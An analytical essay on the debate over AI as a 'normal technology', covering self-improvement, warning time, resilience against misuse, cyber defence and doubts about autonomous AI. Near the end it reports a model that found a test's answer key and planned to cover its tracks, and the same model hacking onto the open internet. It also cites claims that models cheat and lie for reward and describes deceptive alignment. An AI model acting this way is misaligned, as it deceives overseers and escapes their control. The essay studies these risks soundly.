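The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind "AI 2027", regards this as its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his co-authors predict that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They reply that the barriers to diffusion are weakest inside the AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use AI and already put their newest models to work. They also question whether learning from the real world must be slow. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so AI that learned more from each example could learn much faster. This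 is a fair objection to treating the history of self-driving cars as a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build AI that learns so efficiently, and it doesn't address the supply of chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 among the things that could slow progress more than he expects.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is only one input to research, so more of it may not bring proportionally more progress. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used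 its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures warrant caution. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

A simple calculation suggests that self-improvement could be happening even though the pace of research hasn't doubled. Suppose AI took over a share *s* of the work and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed. The whole job would take 1 − *s* of the original time, so research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. With *s* at 26%, it would go about 1.35 times as fast. On these assumptions, AI would have to take over half the work before the pace doubled. The calculation leaves out that AI might also speed up research by trying ideas that people would never have had time for. Still, Anthropic's two findings are compatible, and the lack of a doubling so far is weak evidence of what would happen if the share kept rising.

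Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested the harder part of research directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating the test with one paper's question and GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

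The study counts against the idea that AI can already run a research programme from start to finish, but it covers only two cases, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their newsletter's August 2026 essay on the subject "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which is firm given how early the evidence is. The study also doesn't show how much faster human researchers could work if agents did all their engineering, and a loop could begin while people still chose the questions.

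In 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan how he would respond to evidence from inside the companies that people were deferring to AI systems in many areas, and that the systems had reached the level of a team leader, were making purchasing decisions and were moving significant sums of money. He answered that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's 26% falls short of that, because it covers one kind of work at one company and people still supervise. But it is the kind of evidence he said would matter, and the figure rose from almost nothing in six months.

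### What a warning is worth

If AI capabilities improve gradually, people see weak versions of a danger before the strong one. They can then correct their mistakes and strengthen their defences, so the eventual harm is smaller than it would have been after a surprise. A funder who believes this has a reason to move money away from the risks that gradual progress makes less dangerous.

Narayanan compares society's defences to an immune system. He told Cotra that if weak models spread first, society can build defences that grow along with the models, whereas if policy keeps models scarce, the first one to get loose could be very strong. He gave her three reasons to expect enough warning. He thinks progress will be continuous by default, and that research and measurement can help make it so. He also thinks that without continuity, policy would be in a very bad position, because people could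 demand costly preparations for almost anything, including aliens who might land tomorrow.

The last of these is a reason to want continuity, but it isn't evidence that continuity exists. It does make it reasonable to ask those who want drastic action to name an observable sign that the danger is approaching. Cotra tried to provide one by suggesting watching how AI companies use their own systems, and Narayanan strongly supported the idea.

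Critics of the normal-technology view also mostly accept that progress is continuous. Alexander and his co-authors say their model contains no discontinuities, only curves that rise extremely fast. They compare this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 piece by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues from both camps, also reports that the "AI 2027" side expects continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI automates AI research.

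The two sides therefore disagree less about whether capabilities will grow smoothly than about how fast they will grow compared with how fast people can respond. Suppose people notice a capability when it has reached an eighth of a dangerous level, so three doublings remain. If it doubles every two years, they have six years to act. If it doubles every four months, they have one year. If AI research is also speeding up, and the remaining doublings take four months, two months and one month, they have seven months. Growth is smooth in all three cases, but a government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law could act in time only in the first.

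A long warning doesn't guarantee a response either. Alexander and his co-authors recall the first weeks of COVID-19, when some observers saw cases growing exponentially in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while others thought the bad scenarios required too many unproven assumptions. They add examples that took decades, such as antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage in large cities. They chose these examples with hindsight, and many alarms have come to nothing, but the examples do show that people can notice a problem without correcting it.

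Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that Alexander mostly talks past them in his response. They think the important limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where people can maintain them, so they don't regard self-improvement as the main point of disagreement. For example, a model with a better design would still need permission to run a bank. This answers the claim that rapid research alone would put AI in control, but it deals less well with the timing problem. People would still have to maintain those limits against models that were improving faster than before, and a criminal using such a model would have no reason to respect them.

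In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed lengthening the warning. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), six authors called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. They think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough to prepare. Narayanan is more reluctant to slow development. When Cotra asked him what should happen if a randomised trial showed that AI could talk high school students through making smallpox, he said he would prefer controls on the materials, but could see a case for some form of pause if the evidence were compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers.

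### Why gradual progress doesn't favour misuse work

The argument from warning applies to misalignment as well as misuse. A security team that sees models complete half of a simulated attack can prepare for models that complete all of it, and a developer who sees a model disobey instructions in small matters can fix it before trusting it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect people to shut down and redesign the paperclip-stealing robot in their example long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. If gradual progress makes both risks smaller, it gives a funder no reason to prioritize one over the other.

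The argument from gradual progress to a misuse-first strategy assumes that misalignment is dangerous only when AI capabilities grow suddenly. This assumption has some basis, because in the best-known stories about misaligned AI, a system becomes overwhelmingly powerful before anybody can respond. If misalignment could cause a catastrophe only in this way, ruling out sudden gains would rule out that catastrophe, while misuse by criminals and hostile states would remain a threat.

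But misalignment could also do great harm slowly. Cotra described a world in which company heads must let AI make all their decisions because every competitor does, and remain in charge only on paper. Narayanan agreed that companies are heading towards very heavy reliance on AI, but he compared it to their reliance on the internet and wasn't sure that it was a safety risk. If the systems had subtly wrong goals, each step towards such a world could look sensible to the company taking it, and it might be hard to go back by the time the harm was obvious. A system might also hide its faults during testing, so that even gradual capability gains would give less warning.

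Misuse can also be sudden. Attackers have a strong incentive to keep a new method secret until they use it, so the first public sign of a dangerous capability may be a successful attack. Cotra suspects that the first explosive consequences of AI may come from harmful uses, because regulation and ordinary caution don't hold these back as they do helpful ones. A funder could therefore put misuse first because it gives little warning, which is the reverse of the argument from gradual progress.

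## Adaptable institutions: hardening targets or restricting models

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. People who expect gradual progress to make AI safer therefore also need to believe that institutions can adapt in the time they get. Some think institutions will adapt by default, because banks, hospitals and software companies have their own reasons to protect themselves. Others think institutions can adapt if people invest in it, but may not otherwise. The difference matters to funders, who have little reason to pay for adaptation that will happen anyway.

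### Which version Narayanan and Kapoor hold

Parts of their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute read like the default version. They predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for its caution, leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan says of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

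The remarks about market forces concern accidents, which often hurt the company that causes them. Even for accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation where market forces fall short, and they accept that market forces were arguably not enough to make social media serve the public. Companies have weaker incentives to prevent misuse. If a criminal breaks into a hospital's computers through a software flaw, patients with cancelled operations suffer much of the harm, and the software's maker may suffer none.

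Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can adapt to AI misuse if society invests in defences. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They compare this with the first internet worms, when attackers briefly had a large advantage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies eventually responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor think earlier government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

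Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the United States is bad at building resilience. Congress must pass laws and provide money, agencies must cooperate, and somebody must get information quickly to thousands of organisations that need it. They write that decades of accumulated veto points and procedure have hobbled the federal government, and they call its record on resilience underwhelming. Both sides of the AI debate support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on any of them. The most recent progress they could cite on cyber risks was a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination.

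Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on AI companies partly because restrictions cost more and fail more easily. But the executive branch can restrict a few companies by itself, while resilience depends on many bodies acting. A fair comparison would be between the restrictions a government would actually impose and the resilience it would actually build. A government that can't coordinate may build little, which weakens their policy advice. They answer that the country needs to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, since AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses. That is a good reason to improve policymaking, but the improvements may come too late for a hospital that needs protection next year.

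### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor take their idea of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who describe four approaches to governing a new technology. Two of them apply before any harm occurs. Risk analysis tries to estimate the dangers, and precaution restricts a technology while its dangers remain uncertain. The other two apply once harm happens. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, and resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm while continuing to function. Marchant and Stevens consider the first two poorly suited to AI because people can rarely identify its risks before deploying it. Liability works better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss, and the fear of lawsuits can hold back useful products.

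A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and rehearses working on paper is resilient, because it can keep treating patients after criminals lock its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor say resilience combines action before and after harm occurs. The hospital makes the copies beforehand so that it can limit the damage afterwards. They apply the idea to shocks as well as harms. If someone steals a powerful model or publishes its weights, nobody may suffer at first, and a resilient society makes it less likely that anyone will.

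They sort their proposals into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers |
| Defences that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, incentives for defenders to adopt AI |
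| Measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control | Open model releases, competition between AI companies, several regulators instead of one |

They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three groups. They want governments to pursue the fourth cautiously and to be ready to change course.

Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government might restrict exports of advanced chips, require a licence to build or distribute powerful models, or ban open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that criminals can ignore licensing rules, and that training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would have to watch ever more people. They add that it concentrates the market. If thousands of products rely on the same model, an attacker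 who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them, as worms did in the 2000s, when most computers ran Microsoft Windows.

In April 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that controls which worked for nuclear weapons would become less effective for AI over time. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

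Her argument depends on the difference between frontier capability and a fixed level of capability. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so chip controls can limit how many organisations do it. But the cost of matching what the best model could do two years ago falls every year. A terrorist who wants help with a known virus needs only a fixed level of capability, and a model with that capability will eventually run on a good home computer.

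This is a strong case against trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever, but a weaker one against restricting it temporarily, and Toner supports limited, targeted delays. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about a single point of failure applies mainly to a government that only restricts models. Bernardi and colleagues propose combining restriction with adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They call adaptation a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do, and they define resilience as the capacity to adapt.

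### Why Narayanan and Kapoor want defences downstream

A downstream defence protects the place where an attack lands, such as an inbox or a laboratory supplier, instead of changing the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse have to be downstream, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

In their phishing example, each step the model carries out could also serve an honest recruiter or advertiser. The steps become a crime only because the fraudster's own program connects them and uses the stolen passwords, and the model never has access to that program. If a developer trains the model to refuse all such requests, the developer loses its honest customers. If the model refuses only requests that mention fraud, the fraudster doesn't mention it.

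Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving the model more context, such as the user's search history, would break least privilege, a basic rule of computer security that gives each program access only to what it needs. It would also create a new store of personal data for criminals to steal. An email filter can get better evidence without prying into the sender's life by checking where a message came from, how many people received it and where its links lead. The same reasoning applies to biology. A chatbot can't easily tell a student from a terrorist when either asks about a virus, but a company that makes DNA to order has the customer's name and the exact sequence.

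Safeguards on models still have some use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these safeguards hinder casual attackers, and Hughes and colleagues found signs of this on the underground forums.

Developers can also get some of the missing context by checking the customer instead of the request. In this approach, called staged access, they offer their most dangerous features first to people they have vetted. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a programme that Anthropic relaunched in October 2026 with three tiers. The first covers defensive work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. The second adds authorised test attacks and is open only to organisations. The third has the fewest restrictions and is reserved for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet each member of this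 group together. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, customers outside the programme can still use Anthropic's generally available models to find and fix flaws in their own code.

Vetting partly answers the argument from missing context. A bank's security team and a thief may type the same request, but only the team can show whom it works for. Vetting can still fail if a vetted user turns criminal or loses control of an account, and it can't protect anyone from a model that attackers can download. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again until it complied. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train the refusals away, and the developer can't monitor or ban them. Safeguards and staged access therefore work best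 until an equally capable open-weight model appears, and their value depends on how long that takes.

### How long a target stays exposed

Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It starts when the best models gain a capability and ends when anyone can get a model with that capability. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, but a target is protected only if it can be prepared in that time.

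Suppose an open-weight model matches a dangerous capability of the closed frontier *L* months after the closed model appears, and a target needs *D* months to harden itself against that capability. If defenders start when the closed model appears and attackers have to wait for the open one, the target is exposed for *D* − *L* months when *D* is greater than *L*, and is ready in time otherwise.

Researchers have measured *L*. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks,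 it got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, which suggests the gap fluctuates more than it steadily shrinks.

The values of *D* in this table are invented, to show how the calculation works:

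| Case | *D* | *L* | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| A restriction delays open models by 3 months | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| The target hardens twice as fast | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Cutting *D* by a month shortens the exposure as much as adding a month to *L*. Better forecasts can also help, and Toner recommends them alongside limited delays. If people predict the capability three months before the closed model arrives, and defenders start work at once, the target in the first row is exposed for five months instead of eight, the same as under the restriction.

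The formula leaves out attackers who don't wait for open models. The Chinese state group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used a closed commercial product, and for a criminal with a stolen account *L* may be zero. The formula also assumes that defenders start promptly. A hospital that hears about a new capability two months late needs two more months. Exposure leads to harm only if somebody attacks. AISI's estimate of *L* comes partly from simulated networks without active defenders, and AISI cautions that it doesn't show how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

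*D* is harder to measure, but the software industry's deadlines give a sense of scale. Under the usual convention, which Anthropic described in its May 2026 update on its security work, researchers who find a flaw tell the developer privately and publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If the developer took the full 90 days and users took another 45 to install the patch, the whole process would take about four and a half months. Those users would be exposed for about two weeks if *L* is four months, and not at all if it is six.

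Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will cut its 90-day deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Anthropic considers 90 days unsafe now that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. A shorter deadline doesn't make anybody work faster, though. When Anthropic announced the change in November, it was still holding back serious reports it had filed more than 90 days earlier. It also expects to agree longer timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing an internet standard. For such targets *D* could be far greater than *L*. Patching one flaw is also only a small part of securing a hospital or a power company.

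### The exchange with Derek Thompson

If many targets can't harden in time, a government might prefer to hold the models back. Derek Thompson reached a similar conclusion in May 2026, although he accepts much of the normal-technology view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI he has seen. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to automation.

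He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety. AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't expect, and he thinks this makes it unlike earlier general-purpose technologies. In his view, this difference justifies "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give three features of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. They regard voluntary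 safety tests before release as relatively mild, and controls on chip exports as modest. They object most to licences for new models and bans on open-weight ones, and they ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

The marks are useful for judging how much a restriction limits liberty, but they don't separate nonproliferation from resilience as neatly as the reply suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of DNA orders as a form of resilience. A law requiring it would be precautionary, since nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic, and it would burden companies that mean no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could make a good case that the burden is small and leaves AI research free. But that case depends on the size of the burden, and a small restriction on AI models might pass the same test.

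Thompson leaves his proposed restrictions vague, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain. They therefore argue mostly against a strict regime they worked out themselves, in which the government decides which models anyone may release. They make a good case that such a regime would grow more intrusive as models became cheaper. They don't show that a three-month delay would do so, and they acknowledge that early testing could help by giving defenders more time to prepare.

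Narayanan and Kapoor use history to answer the harder part of Thompson's challenge, which concerns unexpected dangers. In the 1990s, the US government tried to keep strong encryption out of criminals' hands with export controls, and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later governments undid most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Security researchers have also used fuzzers for years. These programs feed software many odd inputs until it fails, and they find flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers became mainly a tool for defenders, even though anyone could download them.

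The precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer finds faults, and turning one into an attack usually takes a skilled person. AI models can now do some of that work too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. Some kinds of resilience, such as a hospital's offline records, help even against attacks that nobody foresaw. Others, such as screening DNA orders, work only against dangers that somebody thought of in advance, so Thompson's worry still applies to them.

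### Who benefits from the same capability

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that finds software flaws tends to favour defenders over attackers, because defenders have fuller access to their own systems and can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. On this view, a developer who trains models to refuse all requests to find flaws deprives defenders of this tool, while determined attackers train models of their own.

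The balance also depends on who is defending. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a dispute from the summer of 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

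Both may be right about the organisations they have in mind. Hugging Face employs people who can use a new model in the middle of an attack. A small hospital may have access to the same model but nobody who can use it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they call for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and small businesses as well as technology companies. Access to AI doesn't give these organisations an advantage over attackers until somebody also supplies skilled staff and money.

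### How institutions adapted in 2026

Project Glasswing is the largest real attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic began it in April 2026. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview that month and began searching their own software for flaws. CNA reports that the partners had found and verified at least 129,000 flaws by July, and that Anthropic had found 5,500 more in open-source software by October.

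The best early result came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, after about 420 in the previous 14 months. This shows that a well-staffed developer can use a better model to fix many more flaws, but not how long each fix took or how soon users installed it.

Most other developers have repaired far less than the models have found. Punto Informatico counts about 135,000 flaws and just over 9,300 patches, or roughly 7%. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by 22 May, and 97 had been fixed, according to the company's count relayed by Openwall (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger again in November.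 The ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These totals measure different things, and the true repair rate is probably higher than the ledger implies. Some findings are new, at least 1,654 are duplicates, and developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic has also kept many details private. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was something fishy about the early data and rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. But even Anthropic's figures show that AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

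People still have to check each report, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and get it to users. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service because they didn't consider them vulnerabilities. As a made-up example, suppose finding a flaw takes three months, repairing it takes three and installing the repair takes six. If AI made finding the flaw instant, *D* would fall only from twelve months to nine. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn also thinks the hard part left is deploying the fixes, and that cheap open models have nearly used up Glasswing's head start.

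A published patch can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Anthropic's security researchers found that AI can now do much of the expert work needed to turn a patch into an attack, so people who install updates slowly face more danger. There is little sign so far that attackers have exploited Glasswing's discoveries on a large scale. VulnCheck tracked 442 officially catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic and identified attacks on only two, though it could not count attacks on flaws that remain secret.

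Restrictions on models came more quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights but first held them back for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. In the calculation above, two weeks adds half a month to *L*, which is enough time to repair an urgent flaw but not to rebuild a hospital's network. The White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't appear to cover open ones.

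A handful of companies could set up staged access in months because they control their own products, but thousands of developers and millions of users have to act before software is safe. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why governments find restrictions tempting, and it suggests that resilience is slow to build even when defenders have excellent tools.

Progress on DNA screening has been less visible. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. In April 2025, Toner pointed to the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as a model for expanding defences. She thought the adaptation buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had just said that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. More than a year later, Narayanan and Kapoor still listed better screening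 among the steps that governments could take "now". Screening defends well against attackers who must order DNA, whichever AI model they used to plan the attack, but much less well against those who can make the DNA or find a supplier that doesn't check.

### Two misuse strategies from one belief

Someone who believes that institutions can adapt with investment could spend money on misuse in two ways. One is to harden targets by paying for hospital security staff, faster patching or DNA screening. The other is to pay for safeguards, customer vetting and short delays to open releases, because institutions that can adapt will use the extra time well. Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner all hold this belief, but Narayanan and Kapoor favour hardening targets, while Toner combines the two approaches.

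The better choice depends on the number of unprepared targets as well as the cost. A delay protects all of them, but it is temporary and must be repeated for the next dangerous capability. Hardening protects one target at a time, but it keeps working against later models and human hackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million dollars could either delay open models by one week or shorten the exposure of ten hospitals by six months each. Hardening would provide 60 months of protection in total. The delay would provide about 230 months if a thousand hospitals are still unprepared, but only 23 if a hundred are.

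Narayanan and Kapoor expect hardening measures such as better computer security to help against misaligned AI as well as misuse. Toner is less confident, because people have long experience dealing with attackers whose tools improve, but no experience with machines more capable than people.

The belief that institutions will adapt by default supports neither strategy. If hospitals and software companies would protect themselves in time without help, public money would add little, and a strategist could reasonably give misuse lower priority. If institutions couldn't adapt at all, hardening would fail and restricting models would only postpone the harm. The case for misuse work is strongest if institutions can adapt but won't do so without help. The slow repairs of 2026 are better evidence that they won't adapt without help than that they can adapt.

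## Scepticism about autonomous, goal-directed AI

Offline hospital records protect patients from criminals, and they would also limit the damage from an AI system that attacked without orders. Whether a strategist should spend anything extra on such systems depends on how likely they are to do serious harm. Many people who put misuse first think this is very unlikely. Their doubt may rest on any of four claims:

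1. AI systems will not act on their own for long.
2. They will not pursue aims beyond the tasks people give them.
3. People will not let them have enough power to do catastrophic harm.
4. If they misbehave, people will catch them in time.

Sceptics differ in which of these they rely on. "p(Doom) Is Stupid", in the Breakthrough Journal, mainly doubts that AI systems have aims of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on limited power and on detection. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call letting AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish "an ever-present temptation", although they expect the risks to discourage companies from going too far. They also accept that AI systems sometimes pursue the wrong thing. For example, an agent trained to win a boat race by scoring points learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing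 the race. They think agents designed this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the climate. On this view, power is what matters for safety, and AI is another tool people can use to increase their own. The important comparison is therefore between an AI system and people assisted by AI. When a task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and keep people in charge of the whole.

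They conclude that people can keep control of AI even as it grows more capable. The title of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (released 9 October 2026), summarises the argument. The show's introduction contrasts the view that AI is an "alien mind" with the view that it resembles earlier revolutionary technologies closely enough that people already have a road map for dealing with it, and presents Narayanan as a defender of the second view.

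Following the road map requires practical ways to limit the power of AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from older branches of engineering to having a person approve every action, because people would soon approve without looking, or a less careful competitor would win. These methods include audits before and during a system's use, monitoring software that alerts people when the system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. A company can also give the system access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and have simpler, more reliable AI systems monitor more capable ones.

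These limits hold only if a system can neither persuade people to lift them nor gain access without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they say that control is much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. The distinction between capability and power offers the least protection against hacking, because learning to break into computers may itself give a model access that nobody granted, whereas learning about finance doesn't give it a bank manager's authority.

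### Earning trust on minor tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep power away from dangerous systems because organisations make new technology prove itself. Their argument has three premises:

1. An organisation lets a system make important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones.
2. A system that takes commands too literally, or lacks common sense, fails at the less important ones.
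3. When the system fails, the organisation shuts it down and redesigns it.

A system with these faults therefore never gets to make important decisions. For example, a robot that steals paperclips from a shop would not be allowed to run a factory.

Self-driving cars fit the argument well. Skorburg (2026) recounts in *Will AI Harm Us?* how Waymo spent more than a decade on its cars before opening a fully driverless taxi service to the public. It began with safety drivers in marked-off parts of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather predictable. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

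But Skorburg thinks companies do nearly the opposite with agents based on language models, releasing them when they are highly capable but far less reliable. He believes this unreliability protects people from an AI takeover for now, and that the gap will eventually close. His contrast suggests that the premise about earning trust describes regulated industries better than software. Carmakers and regulators have reason to go slowly because a failing car can kill someone, but a company can give a coding agent access to its servers in an afternoon and may not learn for weeks whether that was a mistake.

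The argument also assumes that the danger begins when an organisation deploys a system, but a capable system could do harm while its developer is still testing it. The tests on minor tasks are useful only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher.

### Deception as an engineering problem

A deceptively aligned AI system would appear to do what people want during testing and early use, then behave harmfully once it had enough power. If this can happen, good performance on minor tasks is poor evidence of safety. Proponents of the superintelligence view expect a sufficiently capable system to defeat any attempt to detect its deception. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one".

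Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers already test powerful models for deception and that researchers can examine a model's internals. Better AI makes deception possible but also helps people detect it, and defences outside the model can stop some of what the tests miss. These measures make deception manageable only if detection keeps up as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this isn't automatic, because the value of examining a model's internals depends on how developers design the model and how much people invest in the research.

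One case from Anthropic supports both sides. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander describes a test in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key on a misconfigured machine. Anthropic happened to be trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation showed Mythos working out how to cover its tracks. Alexander concludes that a model can register that it is breaking the rules and carry on anyway. But the tool did expose Mythos's behaviour, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, although Alexander thinks Anthropic was lucky to be running it. Mythos also wasn't consistently secretive. In another test, it hacked its way onto the open internet and then posted details of its success on several obscure but public websites.

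Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more worried. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If so, a test that catches crude deception could help train a subtler kind. That may still be an engineering problem, but an unusually hard one, because a model, unlike a bridge, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

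### Whether "speculative" means unimportant

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if people don't know whether its true probability is zero and further observation or research could settle the question.

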